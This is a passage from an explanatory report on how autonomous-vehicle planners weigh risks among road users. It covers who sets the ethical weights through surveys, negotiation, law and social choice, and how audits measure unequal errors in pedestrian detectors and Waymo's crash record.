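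These percentages are based on the risk scores that the planner minimises, not on injuries, and the scores for other road users partly reflect how predictable the car is to them. In real traffic, a more predictable car might prevent crashes by giving people time to react. In this simulation, the other vehicles followed fixed paths, so their drivers' uncertainty about the car didn't affect how they moved. All other road users in a given run also had the same uncertainty about the car, so the simulation didn't include the blind-spot case, in which one driver can't see the car and others can.

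### A planner that learns from ethical or selfish costs

*Learning to Drive Ethically* (Li and Okhrin, 2025) trains a planner by trial and error, using the harm formula and the first three risk terms from Geisslinger and colleagues. The planner chooses a sideways position, a speed and a time in which to reach them, and other software turns these into a smooth path. Training maximises a reward for driving while keeping a separate cost below a limit, using the kind of automatically adjusted weight described earlier. The cost combines total risk, equality and greatest harm for everyone in the ethical version, but includes only the risk to the car in the selfish version.

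They trained the system on 1,300 scenarios from Waymo's recordings of American traffic and tested it on 75 others. The table gives average risks and includes, for comparison, a standard version with no risk cost.

| Version | Cost limit | Risk to the car | Risk to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical | 0.6 | 0.029 | 0.071 |
| Selfish | 0.6 | 0.041 | 0.099 |
| Ethical | 0.75 | 0.031 | 0.088 |
| Selfish | 0.75 | 0.044 | 0.157 |
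| Ethical | 1.0 | 0.031 | 0.099 |
| Selfish | 1.0 | 0.025 | 0.119 |
| Standard | None | 0.082 | 0.398 |

The ethical version was safer for others at all three limits and safer for the car at two of them. Li and Okhrin suggest that cooperative driving protects everyone, which is plausible because keeping a distance from a cyclist reduces the risk to both the cyclist and the car. In one scenario with a crowded oncoming lane, the ethical version stayed behind a cyclist, while the standard version tried to squeeze past.

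The car's risk may have been lower in the ethical version simply because the selfish version only has to keep its cost below the limit, not make the car as safe as possible. The same limit also isn't equivalent in the two versions, because the ethical cost adds up three terms and the selfish cost has only one. If the limit was harder to meet in the ethical version, that version would have had to drive more cautiously in general. Risk also varied widely between scenarios. At a limit of 0.6, the ethical version's average risk to others was 0.071, with a standard deviation of 0.074.

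An ethical cost function doesn't guarantee ethical behaviour after training. Li and Okhrin also trained a system without the part of the network that remembers earlier moments. Its ethical version put others at more risk than its selfish version at all three limits. At the strictest limit, the average risk was 0.213 for the ethical version and 0.158 for the selfish one. Training is difficult partly because the risk cost is nearly always close to zero, so the system has few dangerous moments to learn from. The full system reduces this problem by replaying informative moments more often during training.

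### What simulated traffic leaves out

When simulated traffic follows fixed paths, a planner can look worse or better than it would on the road. In some CommonRoad scenarios, another vehicle slowly drives into the back of the car, which a real driver would normally avoid doing. Some scenarios may be impossible to solve without a collision, and the best entries in two phases of a 2023 planning competition solved only 36% and 50% of the scenarios. But such a simulation also can't show whether a cautious car would confuse other drivers, or whether pedestrians would learn to take advantage of it.

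Many of the scenes are also deliberately dangerous, so the harm totals don't measure injuries per mile of ordinary driving. A model estimates the harm in each simulated crash. If it underestimates injuries to cyclists, a planner that relies on it could endanger cyclists and still do well in the test.

The tests by Geisslinger and colleagues also assume that the car detects every road user correctly, and include only uncertainty about where people will go next. Uber's system in Tempe at first predicted no conflict with the pedestrian. A planner that shares risk fairly would have had the same problem, because it can't properly weigh a risk that the rest of the software estimates as close to zero. If the sensors detect some groups of pedestrians less reliably than others, the planner will underestimate the risk to those groups, even though its formula treats everyone alike.

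## Who sets the weights

Every method described so far needs at least one number that cannot be calculated, such as a cost ratio, a limit or a Gini weight. These numbers come from a system's builders, negotiation with the people it affects, public surveys, law or expert bodies.

### Designers' defaults

The quickest way to set a weight is for an engineer to pick one, run some tests and adjust it until the system behaves acceptably. The first tests of the ethical motion planner gave its three principles equal weights. Even if the weights stay equal, one person's risk counts for less on a busy street than on a quiet road, because the total-risk term is an average over everyone in the scene, while the greatest-harm term depends on one possible injury. Raising one person's risk by 0.1 adds 0.05 to the average if there are two people and only 0.01 if there are ten.

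A manufacturer that sets weights to please its buyers has a reason to favour passengers over pedestrians. Geisslinger cites research in which people agreed that driverless cars should minimise overall risk but tended to prefer a car that put their own safety first.

### Negotiation with the people affected

In a negotiation, a facilitator asks the parties for a ratio, shows them its consequences and lets them revise it. For the braking system described earlier, the facilitator could point out that cutting missed pedestrians from 10 to 5 would cause 162 more false brakes. Anyone who accepts that exchange is treating a miss as at least 32 times as bad as a false brake.

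The weights depend on who takes part in setting them. Philadelphia's 10:1 ratio came from the probation department's administrators, not from people on probation or possible victims of crime. Participants can also exaggerate. If four parties ask for 10:1 and a fifth asks for 100:1, the average is 28:1, so the fifth party gains by overstating its view. Using the median keeps the ratio at 10:1 and removes that incentive, but it also discards an honest 100:1 from the only cyclist in the group.

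Negotiators can't ask for consent to each manoeuvre, because the planner makes a new decision ten times a second, but they could ask for consent to the weights. Geisslinger suggests asking people whether they could accept a proposed setting rather than which one they would choose. Someone whose ideal ratio is 10:1 might tolerate anything from 5:1 to 50:1, and people with different ideals may have overlapping ranges.

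### Surveys about errors

Surveys can reach people who would never join a negotiation, but the answers depend on when and how someone asks. Rude and Shaddy (2024), in *People Endorse Harsher Policies in Principle Than in Practice*, ran six experiments with 3,484 American adults. In the first, two groups read about 10 people punished without deserving it and 10 who deserved punishment but escaped it. One group chose which kind of mistake to prevent before it happened, and the other chose which kind to fix afterward. Two more groups answered the same questions about rewards.

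The table gives the share of participants who chose to deal with the false negatives, meaning people who deserved a punishment or reward and didn't get it.

| Experiment | Participants | Punishments: prevent | Punishments: fix | Rewards: prevent | Rewards: fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unnamed individuals | 296 | 60% | 29% | 54% | 82% |
| Pay, insurance and water use | 917 | 53% | 13% | 43% | 86% |
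| Affirmative action | 983 | 25% | 14% | 60% | 72% |
| Pay only | 565 | 50% | 9% | 48% | 89% |

In three of the four experiments, opinion was fairly evenly divided before the mistakes happened. Afterwards, large majorities wanted to help the people the policy had wronged, either by undoing undeserved punishments or by paying wrongly withheld rewards.

This is awkward for anyone who sets a cost ratio in advance. A panel choosing a detention threshold thinks about errors to prevent, while the public later judges that threshold by particular people who were wrongly detained. The same citizens could support the ratio at first and later object to its results, and the experiments don't show which judgement is better. When Rude and Shaddy asked people both questions together, the answers still differed, so people may not see their two answers as inconsistent.

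One proposed explanation is that wronged people are easier to imagine once the wrong has happened. Participants' vividness ratings were consistent with this, but accounted for only about 5% of the effect for punishments and 4% for rewards.

The finding may not carry over to driving. In the last two experiments, some participants read about a scheme that only measured households' water use, so a mistake neither punished nor rewarded anyone. For this scheme, the difference between preventing and fixing was not statistically significant. Braking for an empty road doesn't punish anyone either. Driving mistakes can also be irreversible, as when a pedestrian dies, and the experiments didn't vary how serious or reversible a mistake was.

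Most of these choices compare equal numbers of each error, so they show which error people think is worse but not by how much. Piotr Bystranowski and Ivar Hannikainen came closer to measuring a ratio in three experiments with 2,492 people. They studied offences that ban conduct only statistically linked to crime, and therefore catch innocent people too. In one scenario, a parliament considers making it illegal to travel from a desert where a violent cult has settled. Participants saw how many cult members and innocent travellers the law would catch, then rated the law from 1 to 7.

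In the first experiment, with 800 people, approval fell by about 0.47 points when the share of innocent people caught rose by 10 percentage points. The share of criminals missed had no detectable effect. In the second experiment, with 751 people, approval fell by 0.55 points when the share of innocent people caught rose by 10 percentage points, and by 0.11 points when the share of criminals missed rose by the same amount.

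Each percentage point of innocent people caught lowered approval about five times as much as each percentage point of criminals missed. Criminals made up only 10% to 30% of the population in these stories, so one percentage point of the innocent was more people than one percentage point of criminals. If criminals are 20% of the population, the figures from the second experiment imply that catching one innocent person lowers approval about 1.3 times as much as missing one criminal.

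The third experiment, with 941 people, avoided this problem by drawing the number of people in each category from the same range, 0 to 100. Approval correlated at −0.26 with the number of innocent people caught, −0.11 with the number of criminals missed and 0.20 with the number of criminals caught. Participants also tended to ask for the number of innocent people first. Bystranowski and Hannikainen conclude that people are committed to Blackstone's principle.

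The results support a greater concern for false positives than for false negatives, but not a ratio of ten to one. A real law that catches one more criminal also misses one fewer, and these two effects together (0.20 and 0.11) are about as large as the effect of catching one more innocent person (0.26). By that calculation, participants gave roughly equal weight to catching one more criminal and avoiding the capture of one more innocent person.

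People's explanations also didn't match their ratings. Supporters of a law said it would fight crime effectively, but the number of criminals it missed had little effect on their approval. This may help explain why the surveys mentioned earlier, which asked Americans about such errors directly, found little support for Blackstone's preference. A designer has to decide whether to use the weights people state or the weights their choices imply.

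Some common attitudes to error would be a poor basis for a safety system's weights. INFORMS's *People Care More About Being Right Than Avoiding Mistakes, New Study Finds* (2026) reports that people in a study cared more about the chance that a prediction would be exactly right than about reducing the size of its errors. A car that predicted pedestrians' movements on that basis might be exactly right more often but also make more of the large errors that cause collisions.

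### Fitting a planner's weights to people's choices

The best-known survey about driverless cars is the Moral Machine, a website where visitors chose whom a car with failed brakes should kill. In 2018 Edmond Awad and colleagues reported about 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Visitors generally spared people over animals, larger groups over smaller ones and the young over the old, though the strength of these preferences varied by region.

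Critics objected to using the results for policy. The visitors were self-selected and disproportionately young men. Every outcome was certain, whereas a real planner chooses between risks. Visitors also had to choose between characters who differed in age or social status, and couldn't say that such traits shouldn't matter. When Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray added an option to treat everyone equally, most people chose it.

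Geisslinger asked about risks instead. In an online experiment, participants answered nine questions as outside observers, each time choosing between two ways of dividing risk between two unnamed people. One question offered these options:

| | Person 1 | Person 2 | Total risk | Difference in risk | Greatest harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 80% chance of harm 0.6 | No risk | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.6 |
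| Option B | 70% chance of harm 0.4 | 20% chance of harm 1.0 | 0.48 | 0.08 | 1.0 |

Total risk is the same in both options. Option A is 0.4 worse on equality and 0.4 better on greatest harm, so anyone who picks it must give more weight to limiting the greatest harm than to equality, and anyone who picks B must give more weight to equality.

Each answer therefore rules out part of the range of possible weights, which must add up to 1. A program tries weights in steps of 0.01 and finds the set that conflicts least with a participant's nine answers. It measures each conflict by how far the weights would have to move to remove it. If several sets fit perfectly, it takes the point in the middle of them.

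Of the 273 people who took part, Geisslinger excluded 26 who answered at least one question in under two seconds. The average weights for the other 247 were 53.5% for total risk, 34.7% for greatest harm and 11.7% for equality.

Geisslinger checked whether the model could reproduce each person's answers without any conflict, and it could for 80.6% of participants. Random answers would pass this check about 7% of the time, so only about 36 of the 512 possible sets of answers fit the model. Most participants were clearly not answering at random.

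It is a weaker test of whether the three principles are the right ones. The program fitted and checked the weights on the same nine answers, so nobody knows whether they would predict a tenth. Other principles can lead to the same answers. In the question above, someone who wanted to minimise the highest risk to any one person would pick B, because that risk is 0.28 instead of 0.48. The program would record this as a preference for equality over limiting the greatest harm. The 29 participants whose answers fitted badly were invited to explain their reasoning, but none did.

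The sample was unrepresentative too. Geisslinger recruited people through LinkedIn and a journal article about the planner. About 80% of them were men, most were German, and many were in their twenties. Geisslinger presents the experiment mainly as a method for connecting people's moral views to a planner's settings. The experiment left out the responsibility discount, so its results can't be used to decide how much less a careless pedestrian's risk should count.

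Participants disagreed widely, especially about the greatest harm, where individual weights spanned about 85 percentage points. Opinion was also mixed on a question that set lower total risk directly against a lower greatest harm. When one option lowers total risk by as much as the other lowers the greatest harm, a planner using the average weights would always choose lower total risk, because total risk has a weight of 53.5% and the greatest harm 34.7%. Averaging therefore doesn't split such decisions between the two camps. Geisslinger accepts that the average is a compromise and not a consensus.

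### Learning values from comparisons

People can also express their values without answering questions about principles. In preference-based reinforcement learning, they watch two short recordings of a system's behaviour and say which they prefer. A program then looks for rewards that would explain their choices. It usually assumes that the probability of preferring recording 1 to recording 2 is

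P(1 over 2) = e^(*R*₁)/(e^(*R*₁) + e^(*R*₂)),

where *R*₁ and *R*₂ are the total estimated rewards. Developers of language models use the same idea when they train on human feedback.

Siddique, Sinha and Cao (2023), in *Fairness in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, changed how the program calculates *R*. Their version learns a separate reward for each user or objective and adds up each one over the recording. It then combines the totals with a generalised Gini function, which gives the lowest total a weight of 1, the next 1/2, the next 1/4 and so on.

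In the earlier delivery example, plan X gives the two districts (14, 2) and plan Y gives them (9, 5). The ordinary sums are 16 and 14, so the formula predicts that people will choose X 88% of the time. The Gini scores are 2 + 14/2 = 9 for X and 5 + 9/2 = 9.5 for Y, so the new version predicts that they will choose Y 62% of the time. Training cycles through collecting comparisons, updating the estimated rewards and improving the policy's Gini score.

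In one simulation, the system managed two endangered species, sea otters and the northern abalone they eat. It could introduce otters, control their numbers, act against poaching, combine anti-poaching measures and otter control at half strength, or do nothing. The new method had a higher Gini score than ordinary preference learning and a standard reinforcement-learning method, and it kept the two populations more balanced.

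*Learning Fair Policies in Multi-Objective Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Sinha and Cao, 2026) used programs in place of human teachers and made some of them deliberately imperfect. These judged short-sightedly, deviated from the expected answers or gave distorted feedback. The method still learned policies that balanced overall performance with equality. This is encouraging evidence that it can handle several kinds of unreliable feedback, but simulated mistakes may not resemble human ones, such as giving different answers before and after an error.

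The comparisons also don't determine how much priority the worst-off user gets. In the 2023 version, the researchers fixed the weights at 1, 1/2 and 1/4, and the program learned only the rewards. If people thought the worse-off user should count four times as much as the other, the program could fit their choices only by distorting its reward estimates. In their June 2026 paper, Siddique and colleagues instead train a set of fair policies for different possible preferences, so someone still has to choose one before the system acts.

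Pooling many people's comparisons can also let the majority's preferences override the minority's. Suppose 70% of people prefer one style of answer from a language model and 30% prefer another. A single reward function gives the first style a higher score, and a model that maximises the score will use that style every time. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* calls this a procedural failure because majority groups dominate what the system learns, and proposes keeping the groups' preferences separate during reward learning. Developers also influence the result when they choose which comparisons to collect. Stanford's course materials, *Machine Learning from Human Preferences*, point out that this choice determines who gets asked.

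### What law and expert bodies require

Official guidance rarely specifies weights; it mostly rules some out and leaves engineers to choose among the rest. In 2017, an ethics commission appointed by Germany's transport ministry published 20 rules for automated driving. Under these rules, people take priority over animals and property. In an unavoidable accident, a car may not distinguish between people by age, sex or physical condition, and nobody may offset one victim against another. But programming a car to reduce the number of injuries in general may be justifiable, as long as the car doesn't sacrifice people who had no part in creating the risk.

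Germany made some of this legally binding in 2021. Its Road Traffic Act requires an autonomous vehicle's accident-avoidance system to give human life the highest priority and forbids it from weighing lives by personal characteristics. The country's laws and guidelines also call for protecting third parties and vulnerable road users, according to bidt, a Bavarian research institute for digital transformation.

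An engineer can follow the ban on personal characteristics by leaving age and sex out of the harm formula, as Geisslinger did. But a collision that a young pedestrian survives may kill an old one, so a formula that included age would estimate the danger to old people more accurately and might protect them better.

The commission's permission to reduce injuries is harder to quantify. Geisslinger reads it as allowing a car to minimise casualties if its programming reduces every road user's risk to the same extent, and considers that the planner meets this condition. In the simulations described earlier, total harm under this planner was 23% lower than under the standard one for the car's occupants, 81% lower for vulnerable road users and 51% lower for other people outside the car. Although these are group totals rather than individual risks, they suggest that everyone benefits, but by different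 amounts. The planner would therefore satisfy a rule requiring some benefit for everyone, but probably not a requirement that the benefits be equal.

An expert group that advised the European Commission went further in 2020, recommending that automated vehicles redress inequalities in vulnerability among road users and that their makers handle dilemmas through shared principles for distributing risk. Geisslinger considers the first recommendation fulfilled because the harm formula accounts for how badly each person would be hurt and the equality term evens out the risks. But recognising that a cyclist is more fragile than a passenger only makes the harm estimate accurate, and redressing the inequality would depend largely on the equality term, which has a weight of 12%.

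The European Union's 2022 rules come closest to specifying a numerical weight. They forbid putting the lives of people inside the vehicle first, which implies that, in a weighted sum, a unit of risk to someone outside must count at least as much as a unit of risk to a passenger. They don't specify whether it should count more, such as twice as much.

New international rules also leave open who sets the weights. According to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026), a United Nations agency adopted the first global regulations for fully autonomous vehicles on 24 June 2026, effective January 2027. Manufacturers must run audited safety processes, test their systems credibly, monitor them in service and present evidence that they pose no unreasonable risk, according to Xinhua's *UN official hails 1st global driverless vehicle rules, praises China's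 role* (2026). Canada, China, the European Union, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States have endorsed the rules.

Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's commentary on the draft, explains that the rules rely on a structured argument for safety instead of a single performance threshold. This suits a technology that differs between manufacturers. However, it leaves a company to argue which risks are reasonable and an authority to accept or reject that argument, and the people exposed to the risk may never see the weights. National rules may be more specific. Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026) reports that China is preparing mandatory standards with more detailed technical requirements.

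### Why combining views is a moral choice

Even with a perfectly representative survey, someone must decide how to combine the answers. Suppose one person thinks a missed pedestrian is 10 times as bad as a false brake, and another thinks a false brake is 10 times as bad as a miss. Their cost ratios, 10 and 0.1, average about 5, so the car should brake when the probability of a pedestrian is above about 17%. But the probability thresholds that follow from their views are 9% and 91%, which average 50%. Both calculations weight the two people equally, but the first favours the person more worried about missing pedestrians.

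Averaging people's weights can also give a different result from a vote. Suppose three people divide their weight between total risk and greatest harm, putting 0.55, 0.55 and 0.05 on total risk. If they face a choice where the option with lower total risk is preferred only if this weight is above 0.5, two of the three would choose that option. The average weight is 0.38, so a system that used it would choose the other option. The average also matches nobody's view, though that alone doesn't make it a bad compromise.

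Voting on the weights is flawed because it gives equal power to people with very unequal stakes. Suppose a town has 90 drivers and 10 cyclists, and a higher braking threshold would give each driver a smoother ride, a benefit of 1 unit, but expose each cyclist to extra risk, a harm of 20 units. The change would pass by 90 votes to 10, although it would do 200 units of harm for 90 units of benefit. Giving cyclists more votes could correct this, but someone would first have to measure what each group stands to lose.

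*Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* (Baum and Slavkovik, 2025) shows that when a system weighs several moral considerations, the rule for combining them also matters. Its example is a program that decides whether to remove the famous photograph of a naked girl fleeing a napalm attack in Vietnam. The protection of children favours removing it, while historical importance and public access favour keeping it. Given these same judgements, a rule that requires at least two favourable considerations allows only keeping the photograph, while a rule that treats any serious objection as a veto allows neither option.

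### Social choice as an answer to moral disagreement

Social choice theory is the study of how to turn many people's preferences into one decision. Its supporters start from the fact that no moral theory has won general acceptance. If engineers wait for philosophers to agree, they will keep using their own defaults. A fair procedure could give people a reason to accept a decision even when they preferred another.

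Vincent Conitzer and colleagues argued in 2024 that developers who train AI systems on human feedback are already combining people's preferences, often without thinking about the method. Social choice theorists have spent decades identifying the faults of such methods. For example, some let people gain by lying, and some can produce a different winner when a near-copy of an option is added. Developers could use this research to at least avoid the known mistakes.

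Baum and Slavkovik object that a procedure only moves the moral questions somewhere less visible. Someone must still decide who has a say, how to measure each person's view and which rule should combine the views. For a car's weights, that includes deciding whether children, visitors and people in neighbouring towns have a say. Defending these choices requires moral reasons, and putting them to a vote raises the question of who may vote on them.

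Mathematics limits what any procedure can achieve. Suppose a city must decide whether its driverless buses should prioritize total risk, equality or the greatest harm, and three groups of equal size rank the options as follows:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | Total risk | Equality | Greatest harm |
| Group 2 | Equality | Greatest harm | Total risk |
| Group 3 | Greatest harm | Total risk | Equality |

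Two-thirds of people prefer total risk to equality, two-thirds prefer equality to greatest harm, and two-thirds prefer greatest harm to total risk. Each option therefore loses to one of the others in a majority vote, so if the city voted on two options at a time, the order of the votes would decide the winner.

Kenneth Arrow proved that the problem extends beyond majority voting. With three or more options, no method can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a consistent group ranking while meeting three modest conditions: the method must follow unanimous preferences, rank any two options only by how people rank those two, and not let one person dictate the result. A designer can avoid this limit by asking people how strongly they prefer each option, but combining their answers means comparing the strength of different people's preferences, which is a disputed judgement.

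Some methods are still better than others despite Arrow's result, and supporters can reply that designers who ignore the result face the same trade-offs without noticing. Baum and Slavkovik want designers who use collective procedures to state the moral assumptions behind them, give people a way to challenge the results, and revise the procedures when the challenges are sound.

They also draw on Amartya Sen's argument that some decisions should belong to individuals, whatever the group prefers. Someone who objects to nudity can reasonably expect their own phone to block it, even if most users disagree. Sen proved that respecting such rights can conflict with following unanimous preferences, so designers can't always do both. The argument supports much less freedom for car owners than for phone owners, because a car's braking threshold also affects the safety of everyone who crosses in front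 of it.

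## Testing a system for unequal and severe errors

A system may distribute its errors differently than people intended, even if they agreed on the weights. To check, testers have to record how severe each error was and who suffered it, then compare each group's error counts with how often that group encountered the system.

### Severity, groups and exposure

A count of all crashes mostly reflects minor ones. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, estimates that in 41% of its reported collisions with vehicles or objects, every vehicle's speed changed by less than 1 mph. Testers therefore count injuries, serious injuries and deaths separately for each kind of road user. They should also choose which groups to compare before seeing the results, because at the usual 5% significance level, 20 comparisons will produce about one "significant" gap by chance.

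Each count then has to be divided by exposure, which measures how many opportunities for harm there were. Different measures of exposure can give opposite answers. Suppose a fleet drives the same distance in two districts:

| | City centre | Suburb |
|---|---|---|
| Miles driven | 10 million | 10 million |
| Encounters with cyclists | 1,000,000 | 100,000 |
| Regular cyclists | 50,000 | 2,000 |
| Cyclists injured | 10 | 4 |
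| Injuries per million miles | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Injuries per million encounters | 10 | 40 |
| Injuries per 100,000 cyclists | 20 | 200 |

The centre has the worse record per mile. The suburb is four times as dangerous per encounter, which suggests that the cars handle cyclists badly there, and ten times as dangerous for an individual cyclist. An engineer looking for faults needs the figure per encounter, while a suburban cyclist deciding whether to object to the service would want the figure per person.

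*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) warns against comparing systems with data that regulators collected for another purpose. California used to require companies to report "disengagements", the occasions when a test car's automation stopped driving or a person took over. Each company chose its own cars and routes, so one that tested on quiet roads could report fewer disengagements without having a better system.

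### Which pedestrians the detectors miss

*Bias Behind the Wheel* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested eight programs that detect pedestrians in photographs, four of them general object detectors and four specialised for pedestrians. The 8,311 street images came from four datasets, and two people labelled the pedestrians by apparent age and gender. One dataset already had labels for skin tone. A pedestrian counted as detected if the box the program drew overlapped the correct box by more than half.

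On average, the detectors missed 43.89% of children and 23.75% of adults, a difference of 20.14 percentage points. The miss rate for children was statistically significantly higher in 30 of the 32 combinations of detector and dataset. The table shows four of the detectors.

| Detector | Adults missed | Children missed | Gap in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 5.2% | 26.1% | 20.8 | 5.0 |
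| YOLOX | 12.6% | 42.5% | 29.8 | 3.4 |
| CSP | 37.7% | 50.4% | 12.7 | 1.3 |
| PRNet | 44.7% | 61.3% | 16.6 | 1.4 |

Of the eight detectors, CSP has the smallest gap between its miss rates for children and adults, but it misses almost twice as many children as Faster R-CNN and seven times as many adults. A carmaker that chose a detector by this gap alone would make both groups less safe, so an audit should report each group's miss rate as well as the difference.

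The detectors' miss rates for female and male pedestrians differed by about 1.2 percentage points on average, which was not significant. There was almost no difference by day, but at night the detectors missed 36.6% of female pedestrians and 33.2% of male pedestrians. The nighttime gap was significant for six of the eight detectors.

The average difference for skin tone was 0.44 points, which was also not significant. Three of the general detectors missed significantly more light-skinned than dark-skinned people, by 2.2 to 3.9 points. An earlier study by Benjamin Wilson and colleagues found lower precision for darker-skinned people, as Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues note in *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025). The results may depend on the detectors and images, and Li and colleagues' data included only 789 dark-skinned pedestrians, all from one dataset.

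Small groups can also make a gap seem to disappear. In Li and colleagues' study, three of the specialised detectors no longer had a significant age gap in wet weather, probably because there were too few children in the sample. The children's miss rates in rain are all multiples of 5%, as they would be with only 20 children. Li and colleagues suggest that rain may reduce bias, but the average gap was 21.6 points in rain and 21.3 in dry weather.

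Li and colleagues think that detectors miss children partly because small figures provide less visual detail. When they repeated the test with as few as a fifth of the adults, the detectors still missed children more often than adults. This rules out the mix of adults and children in the test images as the cause, but not a shortage of children in the training images, because the researchers did not retrain the detectors.

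### Pose, hidden limbs and apparent size

Traits other than age and gender also affect detection. In September 2025, Khoshkdahan and colleagues tested eight detectors on 194,909 pedestrians photographed in 31 European cities. Annotators had already marked 17 joints on each person, so a program could use the angles to tell whether the person's legs were together, as when standing, or apart, as when walking.

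The detectors' miss rate rose most when a person's legs were hidden, as they often are when someone steps out from behind a parked car. Blocking the view of a hip, knee or ankle raised the miss rate by 21.1 percentage points on average, compared with 12.2 points for an arm or shoulder joint and 4.7 for a part of the head. The miss rate was also 6.8 points higher for people with their legs together than for people with their legs apart, and 6.3 points higher for people seen from the side, who are often crossing the road, than for people seen from behind.

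To check whether size explained these differences, Khoshkdahan and colleagues repeated the analysis with only the figures more than 110 pixels tall. Every gap kept its direction, and the gaps for pose changed by less than 1.5 points.

The same check on children would help engineers find the cause of the age gap, but it would measure fairness poorly. A child who looks as tall as an adult in a photograph is usually closer to the car. Comparing the two would leave out the disadvantage that a child 30 metres away looks smaller than an adult at the same distance, which is what matters on the road. For safety, testers should compare people at equal distances.

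With almost 200,000 pedestrians, even a trivial difference is statistically significant. Khoshkdahan and colleagues therefore also report Cohen's *h*, which measures the size of a difference between two percentages regardless of how many people are in the sample:

*h* = 2 × |arcsin √*p*₁ − arcsin √*p*₂|

The average *h* for leg position was 0.16. The formula gives a much larger effect, 0.43, for the average miss rates for children and adults in the earlier audit.

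Miss rates also depend on the detector's threshold. Raising it from 0.25 to 0.75 increased the overall miss rate of one detector, YOLOv12-S, from 20% to 62%. An audit measures miss rates at a particular threshold, but a car may use a different one.

### From a missed image to a crash

An earlier audit, *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (Brandão, 2019), also found higher miss rates for children. Brandão points out that a car photographs the same pedestrian many times as it approaches. Many driverless cars also carry lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses and works in the dark.

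Suppose a car takes ten pictures of a pedestrian, and missing the pedestrian in one doesn't affect the chance of a miss in the next. At the average miss rates in the audit by Li and colleagues, the car would miss an adult in all ten pictures about once in 1.75 million approaches, and a child about once in 3,800. Both risks are far lower than for a single picture, but the ratio of the child's risk to the adult's rises from 1.8 to over 460.

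Real misses are not independent. If a parked van hides a child's legs in one picture, it may hide them in all ten, and then the extra pictures don't help. The difference in crash risk could therefore be much smaller or much larger than the difference in miss rates, and an audit of separate images can't show which.

Detection is also only one step in avoiding a collision. Uber's car in Tempe detected the pedestrian early but failed to predict her path correctly. A car may also miss someone on the pavement without causing harm, because that person never enters the road. A test would measure the danger more directly if it recorded how far away the car is when it starts to track each pedestrian reliably, and whether it could still stop in time.

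### Waymo's crashes by severity and road user

The largest body of real-world evidence comes from Waymo, whose cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. The company compares its number of crashes with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The table's counts for the first three outcomes are calculated from Waymo's published differences and percentages.

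| Outcome | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Pedestrian crash with injury | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Cyclist crash with injury | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Motorcycle crash with injury | 43 | 8 | 82% |
| Crash between vehicles at an intersection, with injury | 404 | 15 | 96% |
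| One vehicle hitting another from behind, with injury | 169 | 88 | 48% |

These reductions are large, and on this evidence people outside the car benefit as well as passengers. The estimate for serious injuries is less precise than it looks because it is based on three crashes. A 95% interval for a count of three is 0.6 to 8.8, which corresponds to a reduction of about 85% to 99%.

The benefit is smallest in rear-end crashes, which make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes but only a sixth of those expected with human drivers. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) separates rear-end crashes by which vehicle struck the other, for an earlier period from 2021 to 2024. Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, but were rear-ended only 40% less often.

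Some of the remaining crashes probably reflect the tradeoff between failing to brake when necessary and braking unnecessarily. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 Waymo crashes that caused an injury or set off an airbag between August 2025 and March 2026. Many involved serious mistakes by other drivers. When the Waymo was at fault, it had nearly always driven too cautiously. For example, one stopped on a freeway near the Golden Gate Bridge.

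### Disputes over the human benchmark

Waymo builds its benchmark from police records and mileage estimates for the counties where it operates, giving more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury crash count, because an estimated 32% of injury crashes are never reported to police. Without that correction, human drivers would be expected to have about 696 injury crashes instead of 1,024, and the reduction would be 74% instead of 82%. The reduction is large either way, but the eight-point difference depends on a national estimate that may not fit these cities.

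Teoh and colleagues at the IIHS made an independent comparison, reading the crash reports and judging which incidents an ordinary driver would have reported to the police. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that, over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes. The reduction in police-reportable crashes was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin Waymo's rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers, based on few crashes. Streetsblog USA (2026) notes that the San Francisco figure may partly reflect inconsistencies in which crashes get reported.

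Critics often object that Waymo drives in easier conditions. The study period included no driverless trips on freeways, where 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes happen, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Waymo leaves freeways out of both sides of its comparison, so the omission doesn't bias the result, but the result doesn't apply to freeways. The benchmark also doesn't adjust for time of day, and none of the cities gets much snow. Gizmodo adds that the public knows little about how often remote staff step in.

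Empty cars are a more direct problem for injury figures, because fewer people are present to be hurt. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found that 52% of driverless crashes involved an empty car. Among the crashes compared for severity, someone was hurt in 14% of those involving an empty driverless car, 44% of those involving an occupied one and 66% of crashes of human-driven vehicles. Counting only occupied driverless cars closes about 42% of the gap in injury rates between driverless and human-driven vehicles.

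Those are shares of crashes, not rates per mile, so we can't tell from them how much of Waymo's 82% reduction comes from empty seats. Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes with airbag deployments also fell by 82%. This is a good answer for collisions between vehicles. Empty seats also can't explain the fall in pedestrian injuries.

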